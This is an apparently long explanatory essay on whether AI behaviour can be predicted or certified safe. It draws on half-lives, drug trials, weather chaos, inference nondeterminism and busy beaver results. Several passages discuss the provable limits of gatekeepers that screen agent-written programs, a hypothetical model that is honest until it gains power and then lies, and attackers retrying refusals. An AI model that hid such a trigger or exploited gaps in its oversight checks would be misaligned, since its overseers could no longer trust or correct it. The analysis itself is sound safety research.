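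None of this shows that the hazard rate falls *within* a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. It gets through the first hour 45% of the time, and when it does, it gets through the second hour 79% of the time. Its hazard rate appears to fall sharply, but only because most of the harder tasks have already ended in failure. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves like METR's, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

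Tasks of the same length differ widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long and never solved another third. Atoms of radon-222 are all alike, so the half-life applies to each of them, but GPT-5's success rate of about one half is an average across these tasks and is badly wrong for most of them.

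Repeated runs can help separate differences between tasks from changes within them. If a task has its own constant hazard rate, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

$$\left(2^{-t/T}\right)^2=2^{-2t/T}$$

which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. A falling rate would make double successes rarer than this, and a rising rate would make them more common. Zhao applied the comparison to METR's records and found no clear case of a falling rate. For all five of the strongest models in the older data set, and three of the five that Zhao could check most carefully in the newer one, double successes were more common.

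That would indicate a rising hazard rate, but only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task lasting one hour. Zhao tested an assumption of this kind on chains of simple sums, each of which used the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, attempted 100 chains eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48, even though those 24 steps were identical. The main cause seemed to be the longer list of numbers in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed a larger effect. In this experiment, the chance of failing at a given step depended on how much work lay ahead, though agents doing ordinary software work might behave differently.

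The half-life is therefore still a convenient summary, but the mechanism Ord suggested for it looks too simple. Even the summary depends on the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change how fast they double. By May 2026 METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks.

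### The argument that word-by-word generation must fail

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, began from the mechanism and reached a similar formula. In talks from 2023 onwards LeCun argued that each token a language model writes has some chance *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability

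$$(1-e)^n$$

If each token independently has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, a 10,000-token output has about a 0.005% chance of containing no errors. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models could not be made reliable without a major redesign.

The multiplication is correct, and the model does write one token after another. The problem is that the argument also assumes errors are independent and final. LeCun has acknowledged that independence is a very strong assumption, and errors actually cluster in difficult places. An error rate of 0.001 per token means an average of ten errors per 10,000-token answer. If all the errors fall in one answer out of ten, that answer contains a hundred errors and the other nine contain none. The error rate per token is the same, but 90% of the answers are correct.

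Correction changes the result just as much. Even if the errors are independent, a model that notices and repairs 99% of them leaves an uncorrected error in only one token in 100,000, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.005% to about 90%. An agent writing software has many chances to correct its errors, because it can run the program, read the error message and try again. METR describes its typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent that could not recover from mistakes would rarely finish such a task.

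The formula is still a fair reason to be wary of long chains without checks. In Zhao's experiment, Qwen3-8B did much better on steps 25 to 48 when it received the correct answer to step 24 and treated the rest as a new task, but someone had to know that answer. In ordinary work, a test or a reviewer may supply the correct answer, but some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be corrected.

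LeCun's argument therefore has much the same flaw as the reassurance that a model only predicts the next word. Both start from an accurate description of how a model outputs text, but their conclusions depend on what the network has learned.

### What testing alone can promise

Testing can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate without a theory of how errors arise. If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. But a rate of 0.1% would still mean a million failures in a billion uses.

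The trials must also be independent. A tester who writes 30 prompts and runs each a hundred times has 3,000 results but may have learned little more than they would from 30 trials, because a model that handles a prompt well once will probably do so again. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Some industries demand far lower failure rates. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that a safety-critical aircraft function, such as flight control, must fail no more than once in a billion operating hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Besides testing the finished product, aviation strictly controls how engineers design and check software.

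Levy and Perl want regulators to set a similar numerical limit for AI systems. They say no major legal framework sets one. An authority would first choose an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool would then estimate whether the system meets the limit, without access to its weights. Their tool, RoMA, makes many small random changes to an input and, for each change, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after rescaling, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold.

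RoMA assumes a bell curve, which lets it estimate the rate of failures rarer than any the testers saw, but the estimate is only as good as that assumption. Levy and Perl report that the assumption does not always hold, for example when language models read text with random typing errors. On networks small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values. The certificate deliberately does not cover attacks.

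Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply a related idea to language models. For each prompt in a test set, they measure the chance that the model produces some unwanted behaviour. When the behaviour is one exact piece of text, they can calculate this chance by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens, without waiting for the text to appear. The highest chances in the set rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so they can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

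A company could use such a forecast to decide that a model which looked harmless in a trial is too risky to release to millions of people. The forecast assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and it estimates how dangerous the worst prompt will be without identifying it.

### Right on average, wrong for a particular patient

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives an unusually firm guarantee of the same general kind. If a network suggests diagnoses, for example, the method turns each suggestion into a list of possible diagnoses that contains the right one at least 90% of the time, however poor the network is.

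To do this, a hospital takes 999 old cases with known diagnoses, scores how badly the network's prediction fitted each one, and uses the 900th lowest score as a limit. The list for a new patient includes every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the limit. If the new patient comes from the same population as the old ones, the score of the true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, which puts the diagnosis on the list. The proof requires no knowledge of the network or of medicine.

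The 90% guarantee is an average over patients. If a tenth of them are children, the lists could include the right diagnosis for every adult and for no child, and the guarantee would still hold. The hospital can guard against this particular failure by ranking children's cases separately, but it can't do that for every possible group. *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* (Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that when patients differ in continuous measurements such as blood pressure, no method can guarantee 90% for each individual without either making further assumptions about the data or giving answers too broad to be useful.

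### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They were already using lithium to treat bipolar disorder by then, and scientists still aren't sure why it works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London uses both drugs to argue that a medical AI system should not have to be explainable if careful trials have shown it to be accurate. Medical theories are often incomplete or mistaken, so London thinks demanding explanations can lead people to trust a plausible story more than a measured result.

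People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress those beats, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. Of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed irregular beats, but the drugs also caused deaths that the doctors' understanding of the mechanism had not led them to expect.

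This is a strong reason to measure what a system does, however well its designers think they understand it, but a weaker reason to rely on measurement alone. A trial with 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. They can do this because most drug injuries happen one patient at a time, which leaves a chance to withdraw the drug before many more people take it.

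### Shared faults, attackers and new versions

Unlike radioactive atoms, which decay independently, copies of an AI model can fail together. They have identical weights, so a prompt that makes one copy behave badly will often do the same to the others. A fault that normally appears in one conversation in a million may appear in thousands on a day when a news story leads people to ask the same question. A company also can't square the failure rate by having a second copy check the first, since both may make the same mistake.

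Unlike medicines and atoms, models also face attackers who search for failures. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who keeps trying has a 95% chance of succeeding within 3,000 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal will usually need fewer. Levy and Perl cite evidence that even trivial changes to a prompt's form, which can be accidental, make leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time.

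A measured failure rate also describes only the version that people tested. A radon atom's surroundings have practically no effect on its half-life, and nuclear physics explains why, so physicists can use a figure from one laboratory anywhere else. Aspirin is still the same molecule it was in 1899, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and there is no theory comparable to nuclear physics for predicting which failure rates will carry over. On one of METR's machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time and its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded every time. A dangerous ability could appear just as suddenly between versions, and developers could not foresee it from tests that found no problem in the older model.

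## The weather: known equations and a limited forecast

Physicists worked out the equations for moving air in the nineteenth century, and nothing in them is random, but no forecaster can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon two months from now. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the reason by accident in 1961, while running a simplified weather model on a computer. To examine part of a run for longer, he restarted the program from the middle, typing in numbers from an old printout. The printout showed only three decimal places, such as 0.506, while the computer had stored six, such as 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, but the small differences from rounding grew until, after two simulated months, the two runs no longer resembled each other.

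The computer was working correctly. Lorenz had run into chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially under exact rules until they are about as large as the system allows.

### A rule that doubles every error

One of the simplest chaotic systems is a single line of arithmetic, applied over and over to a number between 0 and 1:

$$x_{n+1}=4x_n(1-x_n)$$

If the number is exactly 0.75, it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 is 0.75. Starting one ten-billionth higher leads somewhere else:

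| Step | Start at 0.75 | Start at 0.7500000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.7500001 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.7501 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.849 |
| 33 | 0.75 | 0.003 |

Near 0.75, each step doubles the error. Most other starting values never settle down, and for them the growth varies from step to step but averages one doubling per step over a long run. Thirty-three doublings multiply an error by about 8.6 billion, so an uncertainty of 1 in $10^{10}$ makes the forecast useless after about 33 steps. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

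The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average rate at which a tiny difference grows. While the difference is still small, an initial error $\delta_0$ becomes, after *n* steps, roughly

$$\delta_n\approx\delta_0\,e^{\lambda n}$$

For this map λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. When the exponent is negative, small errors die out.

A better understanding of the rule would not help. Mathematicians even have a formula that jumps straight to any step:

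$$x_n=\sin^2\!\left(2^n\arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right)$$

The factor $2^n$ magnifies any error in the starting value, so the formula fails after the same 33 steps. Uncertainty about the starting value limits the forecast, because a laptop that carries a little over 300 digits can compute the thousandth value correctly when given the exact start.

### Why forecasts run out

Forecasters never know the current state of the atmosphere exactly, because weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps. In large weather systems, small errors double every day or two, so halving the initial error extends the forecast by about that long. Lorenz argued in 1969 that these gains shrink as measurements become more detailed, because errors in small features such as single thunderclouds double much faster and then spread to larger ones.

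AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for forecasting daily weather at 10 days and argues that no intelligence, however great, could forecast beyond it. Meteorologists more often put the limit at about two weeks, and its exact length is still unsettled. AI Impacts also gives the example of pinball, where nobody can plan a shot beyond a few bounces. A superhuman player would have to win by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

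Forecasters handle the uncertainty by running a model many times from slightly different starting states. If 40 runs out of 50 bring rain to Leeds on Thursday, they give an 80% chance of rain. Once the runs have spread across the full range of weather normal for the season, the forecast is no more useful than historical averages.

### What chaos leaves predictable

Those averages are the climate, and they are predictable much further ahead than the weather is. Next July will be warmer in Leeds than next January, whatever the weather is now, because the Northern Hemisphere receives more sunlight in July.

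The map has a climate too. From almost every starting value, it spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. These shares can be forecast as easily for the millionth step as for the hundredth, but like the averages in a gas, they don't predict any single value. There are exceptions, such as a start at 0.75, which never leads below 0.1. AI Impacts cautions that such statistics help only if they are stable, which is not true of every chaotic system.

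Chaos doesn't even rule out a guarantee for every output. Since

$$1-4x(1-x)=(1-2x)^2\ge 0$$

no start between 0 and 1 can ever lead to a value above 1. If the specification were "never above 1", this one line would prove the map safe for ever, although nobody could forecast its fiftieth value from a start measured to ten digits. So unpredictable behaviour can still be provably safe, provided the specification sets a bound that the rule respects.

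### One question, eighty answers

A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses tokens. At temperature zero it always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which a large Qwen model was sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

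As in Lorenz's case, the cause was rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A model's answer can depend on how busy the server is, because the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. People often blame the chips instead, since they do many calculations in parallel and may finish them in any order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the main cause, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave exactly the same result each time. When the lab rewrote the relevant routines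 to use one order for every batch size, all 1,000 of the model's answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

The fix required understanding the arithmetic, but not what the network had learned about Feynman. It made the output repeatable but no more accurate or safe. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the fix into SGLang, a system for running language models.

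### How chaotic is a language model?

A language model feeds each token back into its input, much as the map feeds back each number. But choosing a token is a drastic kind of rounding, so a tiny disturbance doesn't change the text when one token is clearly the most probable. It matters only when two tokens are nearly tied for most probable, and then the difference is large.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, observed this in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. They slightly disturbed the numbers that represent the prompt and ran the model at temperature zero. In about 90% of pairs, the disturbed and undisturbed runs first produced the same tokens, while the difference between their internal states stayed small or shrank. Then one token changed and the texts abruptly diverged. Jaca and colleagues see signs of chaos, but they could not obtain a reliable Lyapunov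 exponent because the runs separated in jumps. They also limited the model to a window of recent tokens. With a window of intermediate length, the disturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed, and the runs never separated.

Language-model feedback loops can become chaotic in the strict sense when the output is not rounded to a single token. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed models an average of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The loops either settled into repeating text or became chaotic, with positive Lyapunov exponents, depending on the temperature and a small push to the activations. In the smallest model, changing only how the computer grouped its calculations altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. When the grouping stayed fixed, every rerun matched to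 the last digit.

Jones also proved two results about this loop. For one setting, a calculation that strictly tracks rounding errors proves that the full network has a repeating cycle that pulls in nearby states, so small enough errors must die out. The other proof covers every possible state, but only above a temperature of at least 2,700. In the unmodified models Jones followed at length, the chaos ended at about 1.9, so the second guarantee is far too loose to be useful in practice.

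Ordinary text generation was much steadier in the same study. When a Qwen model with seven billion weights worked step by step through 256 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, changing the batch size from 16 to 8 altered 2.3% of its answers. Three reasoning models that picked tokens at random changed between 10% and 22% of their answers, even with the same random draws. All of those changes were on problems where at least one run hit its length limit. None of the 477 answers that finished within the limits changed, though Jones does not think this settles how stable finished reasoning is.

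Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, gives two reasons for caution about the whole comparison. A signal passes through between 6 and about 100 layers and then stops, while a Lyapunov exponent describes the long run. And the text a model is working on keeps growing, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Farid did find something like a climate in older models that had become stuck repeating a phrase. How often they escape follows a law that chemists use for reaction rates. If the repeated token leads its best competitor by a score of Δ, the odds of the competitor against it at temperature *T* are

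$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

With a lead of 2, they are about 1 to 7 at a temperature of 1, and 1 to 55 at 0.5.

### Agents and small differences

When a model works as an agent, a small difference in wording can change what it does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recorded 60,000 attempts by coding agents to fix real software faults. Even at temperature zero, repeated runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and fixed the fault.

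The totals varied far less. One agent, at its normal temperature, solved an average of 34.4% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between runs. But it solved only 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts, and 52.9% in at least one.

Not every difference between runs matters. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks and found that agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order. The details of their instructions to those tools varied, but this variation had no clear connection with success. An agent's wording can therefore change from run to run while its plan stays the same, just as the clouds can differ between two rainy days.

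### Running it again

A forecaster knows the state of the atmosphere only roughly and can't run it twice. Engineers know a neural network's weights and input exactly, so they can reproduce its output if they also fix the order of the arithmetic and any random numbers. Rerunning the network perfectly predicts its output for that one input, and doing so requires no understanding of the algorithm it learned.

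Rerunning a program predicts its output only by producing it, and for some programs there is provably no general shortcut. Rerunning therefore helps only if someone can check the output before it has any effect. In practice, holding back the first output is simpler than producing it twice. Software can block an agent's command until it passes a test or a person approves it, which also avoids the risk that rounding makes the second run different.

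Agents that act in the outside world lose much of this advantage. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random numbers can't keep a web page or database entry from changing, or a connection from timing out. Engineers can record what an agent's tools returned and replay it, but the replay shows what the agent does only if the world responds the same way again. Very small changes can lead to different results. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes groups of models whose conversations differed between runs even at temperature zero. Each run gave the models different names, and the conversations could preserve or amplify the resulting differences.

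Engineers know an agent's weights exactly, but once it starts acting, they have the same difficulty as weather forecasters. Every web page or reply brings in conditions that nobody measured beforehand, and any of them may change the agent's choice when two options are nearly tied.

### Better forecasts without the equations

Conventional weather models solve the equations that govern how air moves, while Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from records of past weather. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that in 2026, up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than every other publicly available model. It also beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, by as much as 30% at five days. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes Hurricane Isaias, which came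 a month later. Conventional models at first predicted that it would hit southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the model can give up to an extra day of warning.

Understanding a system's rules is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting what it will do. Lorenz knew every rule in his program but could not say what it would do two months ahead, while DeepMind's engineers can forecast a storm without being able to state the rules that produce the forecast. The weather is still chaotic, but DeepMind's model forecasts more accurately in the days before errors overwhelm the forecast, which shows that older forecasts had not reached the limit of predictability.

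Its success is also uneven. It was only about as accurate as the official forecasts on storm strength. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, the model's predicted tracks had the smallest errors of any model, but they initially varied widely from one run to the next, which makes it hard to decide on an evacuation. A learned model from the European weather centre did well on tracks in 2025 but badly underestimated how strong storms would become, and Lowry judged it worse on strength than simple historical averages. Forecasters found that weakness by comparing its predictions with real storms, which they can do within days of every forecast.

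## Short computer programs: rules that fit on a card and behaviour that is hard to settle

Unlike a weather forecaster, someone running a short computer program can know its rules and starting point exactly, but they may still be unable to tell what it will eventually do.

The clearest examples are Turing machines, the very simple computers that Turing imagined in 1936. Such a machine moves along an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. It is always in one of a few states, and a table gives its next action for each combination of state and symbol. This machine has five states:

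| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, go right, state B | write 1, go left, state C |
| B | write 1, go right, state C | write 1, go right, state B |
| C | write 1, go right, state D | write 0, go left, state E |
| D | write 1, go left, state A | write 1, go left, state D |
| E | stop | write 0, go left, state A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. In four steps it writes 1111 and returns to state A on the third 1. In step 5 it moves left and enters state C. In step 6 it changes the second 1 to a 0, moves left again and enters state E. It would halt if this square held a 0, but the square holds a 1, so in step 7 the machine changes it to a 0, moves left and returns to state A. The tape now reads 0011.

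Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989. It stops at step 47,176,870, which a modern computer reaches easily. Nobody found a five-state machine that ran longer before stopping, but nobody proved that none exists until 2024. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would prove it. Mathematicians call the longest such run for machines with *n* states a busy beaver number, *S*(*n*), so *S*(5) is 47,176,870.

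### Settling 181 million machines

A five-state table has ten entries with 21 choices each, which makes about 16.7 trillion possible tables. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group reduced these to 181,385,789 by leaving out tables that differ only in the names of the states or in entries the machine never reaches. Running a machine is enough to show that it stops, if it does, but showing that it never stops takes a proof, because a machine that is still running might stop later.

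Most of these proofs describe a set of situations that includes the starting one and none in which the machine stops. Every step from a situation in the set leads to another in the set. For example, if state A responds to a 0 by writing 0, moving right and staying in state A, the machine will always be in state A on a tape of zeros. The proof in the last section that a chaotic map never rises above 1 worked the same way.

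No general method worked on thirteen of the machines, so they needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than $5\times10^{51}$ steps, so nobody could have discovered this by running it. The group wrote the whole proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, and the check takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, reports that Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's Claude to translate nearly all of the proof for another proof checker, Lean, and that the last missing part followed on 25 July 2026.

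A sixth state adds only two entries to the table, but the six-state problem is still unsolved. On 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent machines once. Whether Antihydra, one of the hardest, ever stops depends on a sequence of numbers that starts at 8. Each even number is multiplied by one and a half, and each odd number is tripled, reduced by 1 and halved, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra stops only if, at some point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. If odd and even numbers turn up like heads and tails in fair coin tosses, the chance that this ever happens is less than one in a number with 224 million digits. This is excellent evidence, but not proof, that Antihydra runs for ever.

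Some hard cases do get settled, and AI has made this more common. About 1,214 six-state machines were undecided when Blanchard and colleagues wrote in 2025, and half as many were a year later. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the drop to the growing use of AI solvers. It also describes a 120-state machine, presented by Joseph Shunia, that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859, is false. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, so Shunia's machine will run for ever.

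A human explanation of the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a readable guide to the proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, but the draft of 22 November still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. So people had a guarantee about the machine's behaviour before they had a full explanation of why it holds.

### No method for every program

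The busy beaver researchers had to keep inventing methods because no single method can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Quanta Magazine (2025) credits Turing with proving this in 1936. Suppose a checker could always give the right answer. Someone could then write a program that gives its own text to the checker and does the opposite of the answer, running for ever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs for ever". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

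Therefore, no procedure can compute every busy beaver number. If one could, it would solve the halting problem for these machines, because an *n*-state machine still running after *S*(*n*) steps will never stop.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from stopping to input-output behaviour in general, meaning which answer a program gives to each input and on which inputs it never answers. If some programs have a given property of this behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

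The proof starts with any program *M* and a new program that runs *M* silently, then prints a password if *M* stops. A procedure that could always tell whether a program prints the password could also tell whether *M* stops, and Turing showed that no procedure can tell this for every *M*. The theorem covers only a program's behaviour. Some questions about its text are easy to decide, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

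### When there is no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has argued since the 1980s that for many simple systems, finding the state after a million steps takes about as much work as running all million steps. He calls this computational irreducibility. A program that adds 7 to its total a million times is reducible, because one multiplication gives the result. The network of counters in the first section was also reducible, since GPT-6 Astra could work out its 27-trillion-step cycle from the weights.

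Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30. It acts on a row of black and white cells, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If the row starts with one black cell, the centre cell's successive colours look random. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the centre cell's *n*th colour always takes at least about *n* steps, so irreducibility was unproved then even for this example.

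Irreducibility and undecidability are different obstacles. Irreducibility means only that there is no way to find the millionth colour without waiting, and anyone who waits long enough will find it. The halting problem has no time limit, so someone watching a program that never stops could wait for ever without learning the answer. Irreducibility also doesn't rule out guarantees. However random Rule 30 looks, the black region can't spread by more than one cell on each side per step.

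If a program may run for at most *T* steps, a checker can always find out what it does by running it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that any checker that is right about every such program must take roughly *T* steps on some of them. The proof uses a short program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes too soon, the program has enough steps left to make the prediction false.

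### From programs to AI systems

Pérez-Acle applies such results to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. The gatekeeper wants a finite rulebook in which every approval comes with evidence that a machine can check. For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can approve all the safe programs without also approving an unsafe one. Violations of this rule are easier to confirm, because an unsafe program will perform the forbidden action if it runs for long enough. If the rule is instead that a program's output must not depend on a secret, or that the program must eventually answer every request, no rulebook can cover all the violations either.

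The proof includes a recipe for a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that is valid under the rulebook, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds some. If the rulebook never approves an unsafe program, no such evidence exists, so the program never performs the action. It is therefore safe but unapproved. A less contrived program tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle still described as an open question in November 2026.

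Pérez-Acle draws a modest conclusion from the theorem, and does not infer that deployed agents will fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the problem cases were rare. Under the theorem, a gatekeeper can also still be cautious, since rejecting every unapproved program means losing only some safe ones.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that a truly general AI can never have a lasting certificate of safety. The argument relies partly on Rice's theorem and partly on a result about systems that rewrite themselves. If the rule for rewriting turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one, then, under some technical conditions, no procedure can tell for every system whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. Gumbau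 Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would need a supervisor too.

The theorem doesn't support the first inference. A system could install a new version of itself only when it has a proof that the new version is safe. Its rule for rewriting itself would never turn a safe system into an unsafe one, so the theorem would not apply, and the system could keep changing. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as a sacrifice of generality, since the system has to forgo improvements that it can't prove safe. That may be a serious loss, but it doesn't mean that no changing system can be certified.

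The same paper also proves that any checker that tests only finitely many inputs, and approves whatever looks correct on them, will approve some system that misbehaves on every other input. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. Gumbau Mezquita then extends the result to every checker that finishes in finite time. This extension is wrong because a checker can also read the program. For example, if a program only doubles its input, one line of algebra shows that it returns an even number for every whole number.

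### Two programs that agree until midnight

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that claims of progress in interpretability are illusory. An AI model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity, at midnight on a particular date, and then to lie. Everything the model does before that midnight fits both rules, so Arvan concludes that no research could establish which one it follows until it was too late.

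The argument is right that any finite set of observed answers fits infinitely many rules. But philosophers have long known that this is true of all reasoning from experience, so if the point were enough by itself, it would undermine everything we learn that way. Every test a bridge has passed is consistent with its collapsing tomorrow. Engineers trust it anyway, because they know the properties of steel and how the load passes through the bridge.

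The argument is much weaker when it moves from observed answers to interpretability. The two rules have different texts when written as programs, and the second must include a check for whether the moment has come. Someone reading the program could find this check years before midnight. Arvan replies, in effect, that interpretability evidence also comes from a tiny share of the situations a model could meet. That is true of recorded activations but not of the weights.

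Arvan's argument is stronger as a criticism of present practice. Nobody can yet read the whole learned algorithm of a large language model from its weights, so researchers rely heavily on recorded activations. A trigger such as "I now have power" might also be spread across many weights and look nothing like a line of code. These are good reasons to doubt a particular claim that a model is safe, but they don't show that such a claim could never be justified. Arvan proposes policing AI systems and giving them incentives, as societies do with people, but this also relies on past behaviour to predict what they will do.

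### What builders can do

The most important reply to the arguments from Turing and Rice is that their theorems concern arbitrary programs, while a safety engineer usually has a particular one. No procedure settles every Turing machine, but Blanchard and colleagues settled all 181 million they needed to. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment: Machines that Halt*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept Rice's theorem but deny that it makes provably safe AI impossible. Builders who can choose which program to write don't need a method that works on every program they might have written.

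A single pass through an ordinary neural network also always ends, because it is a fixed amount of arithmetic with no loop that could run for ever. In principle a computer could check all $2^L$ possible inputs of *L* bits, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out verifying the network, but there may be too many inputs to check in practice.

Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. This works well for guaranteeing that a program stops, since a chain of parts that each stop will also stop. Safety is harder, because two harmless parts can be dangerous in combination. For safety, they propose a filter, a separate program that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a fixed harmless answer. The result is provably safe by that program's standard, even if nobody understands the network. The difficulty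 is then in writing the checking program, which needs a specification of what counts as safe.

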